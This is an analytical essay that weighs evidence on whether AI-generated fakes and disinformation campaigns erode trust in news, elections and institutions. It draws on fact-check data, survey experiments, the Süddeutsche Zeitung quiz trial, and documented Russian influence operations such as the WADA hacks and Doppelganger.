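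Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in a town see 100,000 items in a month. Of these, 1,000 are false, and AI produced 50 of the false ones. The local fact-checkers have time for 20 items. They choose those that look most harmful or that readers ask about, and 5 of the 20 turn out to be AI-generated. AI then accounts for 25% of the fact-checks, 5% of the false items and 0.05% of all items. Fact-checks also overrepresent false claims. As *Fact-check?* (2026) points out, verdicts of "true" or "mostly true" make up only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those on Snopes, another American fact-checking site, and nobody concludes from this that most public statements are false. Fact-checks can also understate AI's share, since fact-checkers may never see a fake that circulates in private messages or one so good that nobody questions it.

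Full Fact's figure shows that AI fakes are common enough to take up a lot of fact-checkers' time, but finding out how much harm they do requires looking at the fakes themselves. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, which Full Fact produced with the University of Westminster, assesses 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and that people across the country saw tens of millions of times. The researchers judged whether each item created a substantively false understanding, then used a harm-risk model to assess whether it could contribute to specific consequences in eight areas, including social unrest, financial loss, damage to health and changes in political attitudes.

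| Assessment | Items, of 112 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Substantively false or misleading | 94 | 83.9% |
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Substantive potential for a specific harm | 46 | 41.1% |
| No potential, or very limited potential | 66 | 58.9% |

Widely viewed items were not necessarily dangerous. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), another version of the same study, reports that 22 of the 112 items passed a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for harm. The most viewed item, a fake image of a protest in Turkey, had over 11 million views on X.

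Both camps can use these results. Most of the fakes were fairly harmless, as the sceptics would expect, but 46 potentially harmful items is not a small number for a sample that wasn't meant to be exhaustive. The sample can't show what share of all AI fakes are dangerous, and the model estimates potential for harm rather than harm that occurred. Full Fact also argues that the 94 misleading items all gave the public more reason to distrust information, though the study didn't measure anyone's trust. Attacks on trust work by giving people such reasons, so an item with no other consequence could still contribute to one.

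AI-generated visual misinformation is more likely to go viral than other visual misinformation, according to 2026 data, although the sceptics Simon and Altay saw no reason why AI content should outperform other content. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) compares types of visual misinformation on social media, and defines a post as viral if its retweets, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. After adjusting for how common each type is, AI-generated images appear among viral posts 1.56 times as often as expected, AI-generated videos 1.25 times, and images with misleading captions 0.91 times. So if AI produced 20% of the misleading images, it would account for about 31% of the viral ones. These figures don't show how much of an ordinary person's feed is misinformation.

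In *False and Misleading Information*, an Usher Institute review for the British government, Harriet Baird and colleagues at the University of Sheffield take a gloomier view, describing the problem as increasingly widespread and intensified by AI. But something can grow quickly and remain a small part of what people see. The claim that average exposure is low therefore probably still holds, though the studies behind it are older than one would like.

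### People already doubt true news more than they should

If people rarely believe false news but often reject true news, then gullibility is the wrong thing to worry about. The best evidence is Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 303 results from 67 experimental articles. In these experiments, 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of 2,167 real-world news items, typically about 20 each. Almost every study showed each participant both true and false items.

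Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of 303 results, and the overall difference was large, at 1.12 standard deviations. They also made larger errors on true news than on false news, but this scepticism bias was small, at 0.32 standard deviations, and less consistent, appearing in 203 results. Among the 42,074 participants whose raw ratings were available, about 80% could tell true from false news to some degree, and 59% leaned toward doubt.

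Participants were selective about which news they doubted. The estimated bias was −0.20 for news that suited their politics, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and +0.58 for news that favoured the other side. They were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases, but they rated news that favoured the other side as less accurate, whether it was true or false.

How far the results apply outside the experiments depends on which news the researchers chose. Nearly all the false items came from fact-checking sites, so someone had already found them suspicious enough to check. For three papers, researchers instead collected headlines automatically as outlets published them. The 10,170 American participants in those studies were worse at telling true from false and leaned toward believing too much. The scepticism bias also varied with the answer scale, from 0.51 with four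 points to close to zero with seven. It is therefore fair to say that people erred toward doubt in these experiments, but they may not do so in daily life, where they also pay less attention to accuracy than when a researcher asks about it.

Even if the bias is real, it gives limited comfort about attacks on trust. It suggests that people are wary of falsehoods, but also that they already reject the truth a little too often, which is what an attacker on trust wants. They do so most readily when the truth comes from the other political side. Pfänder and Altay mention populist attacks on the news media as one reason for concern about this scepticism. Their study measures how much people doubt, but it can't separate doubt caused by attackers from doubt that was already there.

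### Alarm can lower confidence too

Because far more people read about disinformation than are exposed to it, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested whether warnings about disinformation do damage. In May 2022 they randomly assigned 1,790 Americans from an online panel to one of three groups. One group read an article that stressed the dangers of online disinformation. Another read a balanced article that described the same studies in almost the same words, but added research on how few people disinformation reaches and how little effect it has. A control group read nothing.

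| Outcome, on a seven-point scale | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat of disinformation | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with US democracy | −0.19 | no clear effect |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | no clear effect |
| Acceptance of election results | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Support for democracy as a system | no clear effect | no clear effect |

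The control group already rated the threat at 5.6 out of 7, so the alarmist article had little room to raise that rating. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that effects this small after one short article could build up over years of similar coverage.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. They tested six possible consequences of the alarmist article and found two, both only just statistically significant. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six outcomes, although the researchers had predicted both in advance. The evidence that the balanced article greatly lowered perceived threat is much stronger, but whether that is an improvement depends on how serious the threat is, which is in dispute. The alarmist article's apparent effects do fit with wider research showing that warnings and fact-checks can also make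 people doubt true content.

Sceptics who rely on this experiment also have to concede that, if one article can make people less satisfied with their democracy, confidence is not so hard to lower. A forgery can lower it even if few people see the forgery, as long as it becomes news. Most Americans who heard about the Bucks County video probably heard about it from journalists and officials who were debunking it. People can therefore see few fakes and still hear very often that fakes are everywhere, and that idea alone may be enough to damage trust.

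Polls can't easily separate the effect of fakes from the effect of warnings about them. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact, 48% of the British public said that political misinformation had affected their trust in institutions, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). But someone who has seen few fakes and read many warnings might well give that answer, because people are not very good at knowing why they trust something less.

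### Distrust that begins at home

Institutions also lose trust because they make mistakes. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* cites the case of West Midlands Police in England, whose head apologised in January 2026 over an AI error that had helped to justify a ban on supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The error gave people a good reason to read the force's public statements more carefully, without any foreign agent's involvement. Habgood-Coote thinks the fuss over deepfakes distracts people from justified distrust of the media and political systems, and turns a question about reforming institutions into one about detecting fake videos.

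Some distrust is justified. Pfänder and Altay cite research from the United States and Europe in which the public's trust in news outlets correlated strongly with fact-checkers' ratings of them, so the outlets people trust least do tend to publish worse news. A campaign to raise trust in every outlet would weaken that link between trust and quality.

Domestic politicians are another cause. According to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, false claims about the 2020 US presidential election came mainly from political elites and spread largely through the mass media, and a sizeable share of Americans say they believe the election was stolen. Simon and Altay likewise consider politicians' willingness to lie much more important than AI. They worry that attention to AI distracts from the intimidation of election officials and attacks on journalists.

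Institutional failure and partisan attacks call for different conclusions. When people trust an institution less because it failed, their trust may be better calibrated, and no attack has taken place. A politician who falsely claims that officials rigged a count is attacking trust just as a foreign forger would, usually with a much larger audience. People who watch only for foreign agents and deepfakes will miss such attacks, but that doesn't show that the danger is small.

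### Faked photographs did not end trust in photography

Rini, who fears for the epistemic backstop, assumes that before deepfakes, viewers of a video didn't have to trust anyone else. Habgood-Coote replies that they always depended on other people, though not on any one person. Someone reading a thermometer depends on the people who designed, made and maintain it, and on the standards they follow. Similarly, people could rely on news photographs because the profession punished photographers who doctored them. Passing off a deepfake as real breaks such standards, but so do misleading edits, slowed-down clips and old footage with a new caption. Deepfakes therefore make recordings less reliable without changing what kind of evidence recordings are. On this view, anyone who considers deepfakes fatal to that evidence has to explain why the enormous amount of earlier fakery wasn't.

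In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who used multiple exposures to put ghosts in photographs, a columnist in the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War, and the editor of a photography magazine wrote that everybody faked. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), Habgood-Coote's short version of the argument, treats American illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s as perhaps the best historical test of the predictions about deepfakes. If those predictions were right, readers should have become sceptical of news photographs in general. Instead, according to the historian Andie Tucher, photographers argued over what was acceptable, "fake" became an insult, and photojournalism grew into a profession with rules against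 manipulation.

The history is good evidence against collapse, but weaker evidence that the transition did no harm. New norms took decades to develop, and one New York newspaper was still printing composite pictures as genuine in the 1920s. The norms also worked on people with names and careers to protect, and the maker of an anonymous deepfake risks neither. Habgood-Coote observed that most deepfakes were clumsy, such as a 2022 video in which President Zelensky's head sat off-centre on his neck. That observation is now out of date, and even Simon and Altay accept that AI can produce plausible false audio and video. A change of degree can also cause a serious loss of evidence without any change in kind. In the earlier example of the bribery video, a viewer's belief fell from 0.98 to 0.67 when fakes went from rare to common.

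### What an average can hide

The best reply to the sceptics is that average exposure is low, but the average is not what matters. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch concede part of this, noting that studies of reach and effects tend to describe the average citizen and provide little evidence about fringe communities. They also exclude from their argument countries at war, such as Ukraine, and those under heavy foreign pressure, such as Taiwan.

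False information can be rare over a year but concentrated on a single day. Someone who reads 50 items a day reads 18,250 in a year. If 20 of them are false, the yearly share is about 0.1%, but if all 20 arrive on election day, they make up 40% of that day's reading. A similar concentration can occur after a shock, when people want information before reliable outlets have any. In the summer of 2024, after a 17-year-old killed three girls in Southport in northern England, false claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online and contributed to riots in several English towns. This was an example of persuasion, because the claims did damage by being believed, but doubts about a vote count could also spread before reliable information is available. Simon and Altay also acknowledge that AI content could have more effect where little other information is available.

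A campaign can do serious harm by convincing a group too small for surveys to detect. If it convinces 0.5% of adults that election officials are criminals, a survey of 1,000 people will find about five of them, too few to distinguish from noise. In a country with 50 million adults, that is 250,000 people, and very few are needed to threaten a county's election staff into resigning. The sceptics' finding that misinformation is concentrated among people who seek it out is reassuring about most of the population, but it doesn't rule out harm from that small group.

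The argument from slow change has the least evidence behind it. Carr and Köhler think the greater risk may be that people tire of sorting through mediocre AI content and give up on political information altogether. An experiment with about 600 people in each group, like Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's, would probably fail to detect a drop of 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. Forty such drops would total two points if they added up, but almost nothing if each faded within a week. To be consistent, both the sceptics and their critics have to treat alarmist articles and forgeries alike, assuming either that the effects of both add up or that the effects of both fade. People who predict a slow decline also need to say how large it should be and by when, because otherwise they could dismiss every reassuring result as too early.

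## The case that doubt sends people to better sources

Some people argue that fakes may lower trust in every news outlet and still make the reliable ones more valuable, because readers who can't tell real pictures from fake ones have more need of someone who can. This contradicts a view mostly shared by people who fear a collapse of trust and people who think the fear is overblown, that a fall in trust is bad for honest outlets. The economist Filipe Campante said in a Nieman Lab article, reposted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". If so, an attacker who floods the internet with junk may help the best newspapers.

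In the working paper *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2025), Campante, Ruben Durante, Felix Hagemeister and Ananya Sen modeled the idea and tested it in a field experiment. Campante, Durante and colleagues presented fuller results in July 2026, in conference slides with the same title.

### Why a less trusted newspaper can be worth more

Readers in the model want accurate information. Each outlet sends them a noisy signal, and the higher the signal's variance (the amount of noise), the lower the demand for the outlet. AI fakes add up to ∆ to each outlet's variance. If every outlet's variance rose by the full ∆, demand for high-quality outlets would fall, because the new noise would swamp much of the advantage that readers pay for. But a trustworthy outlet can limit the damage, for instance by checking its pictures, so its variance rises by only α∆, where α is between 0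 and 1.

An invented example shows how trust and demand can move in different directions. A reader starts with an uncertainty of 1 about an event and can follow either a newspaper with a variance of 0.5 or a free social media feed with a variance of 1. After reading a source with variance v, a rational reader is left with an uncertainty of v/(1 + v). Fakes are then introduced, with ∆ = 1.

| Situation | Uncertainty left by the newspaper | Uncertainty left by the feed | Newspaper's advantage |
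|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| After, newspaper no better protected (α = 1) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| After, newspaper half protected (α = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| After, newspaper well protected (α = 0.2) | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the newspaper has become less accurate, so the reader is right to trust it less. But the feed has become much worse, so the reader should now pay more for the newspaper. The break-even point in this example is α = 0.5, so a newspaper that is only slightly better than the feed at keeping out fakes still loses demand. Even with α fixed at 0.2, the newspaper's advantage falls below its original level once ∆ passes 14.5, because by then the reader learns very little even from the newspaper.

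Campante and colleagues extend the model by letting outlets choose how much to spend on lowering α. Better outlets spend more, and a rise in misinformation generally makes outlets invest more in being trustworthy. When outlets also set their own prices, the trustworthy ones can charge more and still sell more. This benefits those newspapers, but the higher prices are worse for people who can't afford them.

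The disagreement with Edmond and Lu's model of confusion is mostly about α. In their model, no outlet protects people from the confusion, which roughly corresponds to α being 1 for everyone.

### The quiz at Süddeutsche Zeitung

Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ) is Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper and had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Hagemeister works there as a data scientist. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, SZ emailed subscribers and showed a pop-up to 1% of its website's visitors, inviting them to take a short quiz. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 17,199 participants one of two versions.

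In the AI version, readers saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-generated image, and had to say whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. They got 28% right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. More than a third got every pair wrong, and only 207 of about 8,500 got all three right. The control group saw similar pairs of real photographs, had to say which countries they came from, and got 88.4% right.

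| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz compared with the control quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation (0 to 6) | +0.22 points, or 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust in SZ (0 to 3) | −0.02 points, or 0.06 standard deviations |
| Average trust in six outlets and platforms (0 to 3) | −0.04 points, or 0.09 standard deviations |
| Stated willingness to pay for SZ | no clear effect |
| Daily visits to SZ, first three days | +0.11 visits, or about 2.5% |
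| Subscriber attrition after five months | about a third lower |

The working paper's abstract reports a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations, but the slides report 0.05. The appendix tables explain the difference. Average trust across all six outlets fell by 0.037 points, which is 0.09 of that average's standard deviation (0.397) and rounds to 0.1. Trust in each single outlet fell by between 0.04 and 0.07 of its own standard deviation, and the slides' 0.05 is typical of that range. People differ less in their average opinion of six outlets than in their opinion of any one, so a similar drop in points is larger in standard deviations for the average.

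The drop is tiny by either measure. Trust in SZ fell from about 2.91 to 2.89 out of 3, equivalent to one reader in fifty moving down one step. This should reassure anyone who fears that brief exposure to AI fakes will wreck confidence in good newspapers, at least among readers who trust them this much to begin with.

The gains for SZ are small too. For every nine readers who took the AI quiz, SZ got about one extra visit a day. When Campante and colleagues looked at each five-day period separately, only the first showed a clear effect. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, an article for a publishers' trade body, describes the effect as lasting more than two weeks, which is true of the average over the whole fortnight.

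The effect on subscriptions is the more interesting result because it grew with time. After five months, roughly 4.1% of the control group had cancelled, compared with 2.9% of those who took the AI quiz. That is a surprisingly large difference for a quiz that took about four minutes, and Campante and colleagues value it at €456,000 a year. But they could follow only 6,158 subscribers, about half of them in each group, so the difference amounts to about 37 people who would otherwise have cancelled. It is statistically significant, but a second experiment should confirm it before anyone relies on it heavily.

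It is also unclear why the quiz worked. In the model, readers value SZ more because everything else has become less reliable. But the quiz came from SZ itself, so readers may instead have concluded that SZ takes fakes seriously, which would make the quiz partly an advertisement. Campante and colleagues rule out some other explanations. The extra visits were not to other SZ surveys and did not come through social media, and readers did not click on more articles about AI. The increase seems to come mostly from political and economic news, while visits to sports articles did not rise.

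Daily visits rose by 0.12 among readers who found the AI quiz hard, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.02 among the rest. Price adds that readers who struggled kept their confidence in SZ and were willing to pay 3.5% more for it. This fits the theory well, since people who discover that they can't spot fakes should want help. But difficulty wasn't randomly assigned, and readers who say they found the quiz hard may differ from the others in many ways. Campante (2025) had also described the direction of such subgroup effects as ambiguous in the trial's registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News*, so the theory hadn't predicted this pattern.

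A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern about misinformation or on trust in any of the six outlets. It was precise enough to rule out a rise in concern close to the original 0.31 standard deviations, but not a fall in trust as small as the original one. Its respondents also rated SZ at 2.997 out of 3 on average, so they don't represent people whose trust was wavering. The worry probably wore off within a year. If so, any lasting effect on subscriptions would need another explanation, perhaps habit.

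Campante and colleagues have since run a larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). They planned to split about 150,000 SZ subscribers into three equal groups. The first would get an email with an article and quiz on how to spot deepfake videos, the second an email with an unrelated SZ story, and the third no email. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the subject of deepfakes matters or any email from the newspaper brings readers back. The registration, last updated in October 2025, lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

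### Why print gained trust in American experiments

Trust in SZ fell slightly even as people read it more, but in American experiments, trust in newspapers rose. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (Thorson, 2024) first analysed more than 800 articles about misinformation in four large news outlets and found that about two-thirds of the coverage at least partly blamed social media. It then tested how such coverage affects readers.

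In the first experiment, in 2019, some of the 3,507 participants rated how interesting they found headlines that were nearly all about misinformation. Others rated election headlines or saw none. Thorson had predicted that the misinformation headlines would lower trust in the media, but they raised it by about 0.1 on a four-point scale. People who read them also gave higher estimates of how much of the news on social media is misinformation, and lower estimates for newspapers and television.

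The second experiment used a much milder prompt on a nationally representative sample of 2,118 people. Half the participants were asked at the start how closely they were following news stories about the spread of political misinformation, and the other half were asked at the end. This reminder lowered trust in news on social media and raised trust in print. Participants' estimate of the share of misinformation in print fell from 30.3% to 27.6%. Republicans and Democrats did not react differently, even though Republicans trust the press much less.

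A small third study of 240 people suggests why. After reading headlines about misinformation, 58% of participants mentioned professional standards, such as checking sources, when they explained which news they trust, compared with 45% after reading election headlines. Fewer people mentioned bias. Reading about misinformation therefore seems to make people judge outlets by professional standards, which newspapers tend to meet.

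The results probably differ for two reasons. Thorson's participants read about a problem that the headlines largely blamed on someone else, whereas the SZ readers failed a test on the kind of photograph that newspapers print. The SZ readers also trusted SZ so much already that their trust score had almost no room to rise. Both studies are compatible with the idea that doubt can improve the relative standing of established outlets. But Thorson measured opinions straight after a few headlines or a single question, before AI images had become convincing, and didn't test whether anyone went on to read a newspaper.

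### Readers without a good source to turn to

About 94% of the people who took the SZ quiz already subscribed to SZ, so participants didn't have to find a better source and only used one they already had slightly more. The researchers tracked visits only to SZ, so the extra visits could have replaced time on TikTok or time with an equally good broadcaster.

The least attached readers in the sample may hint at what would happen elsewhere. These light readers became just as concerned about misinformation as heavy readers, but their visits did not rise measurably. This is weak evidence, because they visited SZ only about once every three days and the study could not have detected a 2.5% increase from so low a base. Still, the finding that doubt increases visits comes from people who were already reading a lot.

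Someone with no trusted source is worse off in the model too. In the example above, the uncertainty of a reader who has only the feed rises from 0.50 to 0.67 without any benefit. Such a reader may give up on news or look for something else. Rasul (2025) notes in *It's All Fake News* that as people grow more sceptical of news outlets, they turn to alternative channels, and these are not necessarily better.

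Readers who trust a misleading source are a harder problem for the theory, because demand depends on the α they believe a source has, not its true α. Suppose a reader wrongly thinks that a partisan website checks everything carefully. Fakes elsewhere then increase the site's apparent advantage from 0.17 to 0.25, just as they would for an honest newspaper, and the reader becomes more attached to it. A politician who discredits the press, as in Szeidl and Szucs's model, can deliberately create this kind of mistake.

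People do make such mistakes. Many websites with names like Detroit City Wire imitate local newspapers but promote a political agenda and use AI to produce much of their content. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pink slime alert* reports that in a study led by the political scientist Kevin DeLuca, almost half of readers preferred the algorithmically generated sites to traditional ones. Another economic model, *Generative AI and deceptive news consumption* (2023), predicts that early generative AI will lead people to spend more time on deceptive articles, and that readers will start to benefit only once the technology passes a certain threshold.

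Good outlets can also lose readers who wrongly suspect them of using fakes. For *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article from The Conversation, an outlet written largely by academics, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image. When the photograph was real and had no credit, 47% of readers said AI had made it. Printing the agency's credit lowered this only to 43%. The choice of picture made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter, but those who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was real.

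Adena and colleagues treat the belief as the cause, which goes somewhat too far because they asked about the picture after people had decided on the newsletter. Someone who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to call its photograph fake. But if they are even partly right, a newspaper can check every picture and still not earn readers' trust for doing so. An attacker would then do better to damage the reputation of the outlets that check than to add to the junk elsewhere, since that reputation lets those outlets gain from other people's fakes.

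## What influence campaigns against elections, media and inspectors have done

At least one attacker seems to have directly targeted the reputation of institutions that check facts. In October 2018, US prosecutors charged seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, with hacking the organisations that had exposed Russia's doping of its own athletes. This case is the clearest sign that attackers sometimes aim to damage trust itself. In most other well-documented campaigns, the attackers had mixed aims, and hardly anyone has measured how the campaigns affected trust.

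### Anti-doping officials and chemical weapons inspectors

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) coordinates drug testing in sport worldwide. On 18 July 2016 an investigator it had appointed published the McLaren Report, which described how the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment*, someone began scanning WADA's network for weak points the same day. A week later, one day after the International Olympic Committee let sports federations exclude Russian athletes from the Rio Games, the hackers tried to knock WADA's website offline with a flood of traffic. In early August they registered a web address one letter away from WADA's and sent eleven employees emails designed to steal their passwords. When hacking from Russia didn't get them the access they wanted, officers flew to Rio and Lausanne and broke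 into the Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials were using.

On 12 September 2016 a supposed activist group, the Fancy Bears' Hack Team, began publishing the stolen files. It eventually released private or medical information about some 250 athletes from almost 30 countries. The files included therapeutic use exemptions, which let an athlete take an otherwise banned drug for a medical reason. The hackers altered some of the WADA documents, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence*. Genuine exemptions were useful to them too. An exemption normally shows the rules working as intended, but without that context it can look like proof that Western athletes dope with permission. A reader who saw it that way could conclude that everyone cheats and the testers play favourites, without believing that Russia was innocent.

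The evidence of intent is unusually good in this case. Prosecutors say one goal of the conspiracy was to "undermine, retaliate against and otherwise delegitimize" the work of anti-doping officials. The timing and publicity are consistent with that goal, since the hackers wrote to about 186 reporters to promote the leaks. Someone who only wanted to read WADA's email would have had no reason to publicize it. But the indictment also mentions swaying public opinion in Russia's favour and falsely accusing clean athletes, which are ordinary persuasion. All of this is alleged, and the officers are presumed innocent. Prosecutors counted the athletes exposed and the reporters contacted, but did not measure whether anyone trusted WADA less.

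The case of the chemical weapons inspectors is weaker. In April 2018 four GRU officers travelled on diplomatic passports to The Hague, home of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which was investigating chemical attacks in Syria and the poisoning of a former GRU officer in Britain. They parked a rental car with Wi-Fi hacking equipment in the boot next to the OPCW's building, and planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that was analysing samples for the OPCW. Dutch military intelligence stopped them. Data on the abandoned equipment showed that it had also connected to the Lausanne hotel network where the hackers had broken into an anti-doping official's laptop.

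The Dutch stopped the operation early, so nobody can know whether the officers meant to leak and distort what they found or just wanted to learn what the inspectors knew. Governments routinely spy on investigations that concern them. John Demers, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, said in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security John C. Demers Delivers Remarks* that the case was part of a wider pattern of Russian operations "aimed at muddying or altering perceptions of the truth". That phrase covers both attacks on trust ("muddying") and persuasion ("altering"), so even the prosecutors didn't commit to one.

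### Forged evidence of fraud in 2024

A week after blaming Russia for the Bucks County ballot video, ODNI (2024), again with the FBI and CISA, attributed another video to Russian actors, in which people claimed to be Haitians voting illegally in several Georgia counties. On 4 November, the day before the election, the agencies also blamed Russian actors for an article claiming that officials across the swing states planned to stuff ballot boxes and stage cyber attacks, and for a fake interview in which the speaker described forged overseas ballots and voter rolls changed to favour Kamala Harris in Arizona. The agencies judged that this material was meant to undermine the legitimacy of the election and make voters afraid, and warned that it could incite violence against election officials.

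As with Bucks County, the agencies published little of their evidence, but the subject matter supports their judgement. A forger who only wanted to hurt Harris could have invented scandals about her. Faking footage of vote counting suggests that the aim was at least partly to create doubt about the count.

But the fakes were also partisan. In the Bucks County video the worker tears up Trump ballots, and in the Arizona interview the fraud helps Harris. An attacker who wanted Americans to distrust the result whoever won should also have forged cheating against Harris. The forgers may have been preparing an excuse for Trump's supporters to reject a defeat, which would be an attack on trust that works only if Trump loses. Or they may have been campaigning, because voters who think the other side is stealing the election may be angry enough to turn out. The statement on the Georgia video also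 attributes to Russian actors a video accusing someone linked to the Democratic ticket of taking a bribe from an entertainer, an accusation unrelated to vote counting.

Trump won, so the people most likely to believe these videos had no defeat to dispute. That makes 2024 a poor test of what the forgeries could do. The agencies did not estimate how many people the videos convinced or how many trusted the count less because of them.

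### The 2026 midterms

By September 2026, Russia had launched new operations against the 3 November midterm elections, some of them using AI-generated disinformation, according to a New York Times report summarised in NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). After lawmakers received a classified assessment, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, described the aim to reporters, saying the Russians were throwing out "chaos, don't trust your institutions, voting machines" (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*).

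Much of the material that researchers and journalists identified looks more like negative campaigning. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) describes deepfaked celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. Other fakes accused Democratic candidates of corruption. Himes and Senator Mark Warner also told reporters that Russia opposed candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine, which is a policy goal rather than a wish for general confusion. Both lawmakers are Democrats, the party the fakes mostly attacked, but independent researchers described the operations similarly.

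NPR traced how one of the two fraudulent videos about a Democratic Senate candidate spread. An account with few followers, created the month before, posted both videos on X. A network of 15 apparent bots shared the post at once. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings reposted one of the videos, and smaller accounts then pasted those posts under the messages of politicians and journalists. The threat-intelligence company Alethea counted about 857,000 views for one video within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

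The view count is high, but a view may last a second or come from a bot, and the count doesn't show what viewers concluded. Linvill, the Clemson researcher, doubts that such videos change many minds. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, adding that an operation can still reinforce what people already believe. That would include doubt, so someone who already suspects the voting machines may need only one more clip to feel sure.

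The classified assessment contained no sign that any country was trying to hack election systems or tamper with votes. This fits Farrell and Schneier's argument that attacking beliefs is relatively easy, but one would also expect it if the systems were well defended.

Before the 2026 vote, cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners was weakening while AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce, according to DiMolfetta's sources in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026). A county that debunks a fake may therefore have fewer partners to back it up than Bucks County had.

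Russia isn't the only buyer or seller in this market. In *Nätverket Holiday* (August 2026), Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF) described a partly AI-driven network of about 1,200 accounts on X. The agency judged that a state had bought the network from a company in East Asia and used it against Sweden and several other countries in 2025 and 2026. The accounts posted over 50,000 times, a modest average of about 42 posts each. Hiring a network makes intent harder to work out because the people who run the accounts and the people who choose the targets work for different organisations.

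### Doppelganger and its customers

The campaign that researchers call Doppelganger left much better evidence about motive, because someone leaked thousands of its operators' files. It began in 2022 and worked by cloning news websites. A reader who followed a link might land on what looked like *The Washington Post* or *Der Spiegel*, at an address that seemed right at a glance. One story on the page was planted, while the links to other stories led to the real newspaper. Paid advertisements, influencers and fake profiles sent people to the clones.

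In September 2024 the US government moved to seize 32 of the campaign's web domains. In the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent said that the Social Design Agency (SDA) and two other Russian organisations ran the campaign under the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration.

Sowing mistrust seems to have been a secondary aim at most for the cloned newspaper sites, though they may well have taught some readers to doubt the real newspapers. The affidavit's summary of the campaign's aims begins with reducing support for Ukraine, promoting pro-Russian policies and influencing voters. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) does count sowing mistrust in Western democracies among the campaign's aims. But the disguise works only on readers who trust the newspaper being copied, so the operators would have undermined their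 own method if they had destroyed the credibility of *Der Spiegel*.

Leaked performance targets also concern winning support and don't mention trust. *Engineering Human Souls*, by pdjukes, reports that one internal document defined success in Germany as the far-right party AfD reaching 20% in the polls, and that a parallel paper set the same figure for Marine Le Pen's National Rally in France. Such targets are also convenient for a contractor, who can claim credit even if the party reaches 20% for other reasons.

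The cloned sites had a small reach for such a famous campaign. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that SDA's advertisements drew over 123,000 clicks in the European Union, a bloc of some 450 million people, after the EU sanctioned the company in July 2023. It also estimates that Facebook's owner, Meta, earned at least $338,000 from the advertisements, or about $2.75 a click. The advertisements appeared on many more screens, but most people scrolled past. A sister campaign called Undercut used AI-enhanced videos that imitated news organisations. Recorded Future (2024), a commercial intelligence firm, judged that it got very little engagement and very likely had minimal impact on public opinion.

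The operators described the campaign differently to their customers. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the leaked files and described them in Jurecic, Rid and Patja's *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the campaign. A promotional video made for the Presidential Administration began with the fact that Western researchers had exposed the campaign and named it. In some reports, SDA boasted of this exposure before giving any figures on what it had done. Rid concluded that the company's most important audience was the Kremlin, which paid for the work, rather than the Germans or Americans who were supposed to read it.

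Pamment and Tsurtsumia reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 leaked documents. They found that others had overestimated the campaign's impact and that SDA had used the countermeasures against the campaign to strengthen its own position.

### Perception hacking

Attackers can also use a perception hack, in which they make people believe that interference is more widespread and powerful than it is. The fear of interference then causes damage that the interference itself couldn't. Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, defined the term in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* (2020) as "an attempt to weaponize uncertainty to sow distrust and division".

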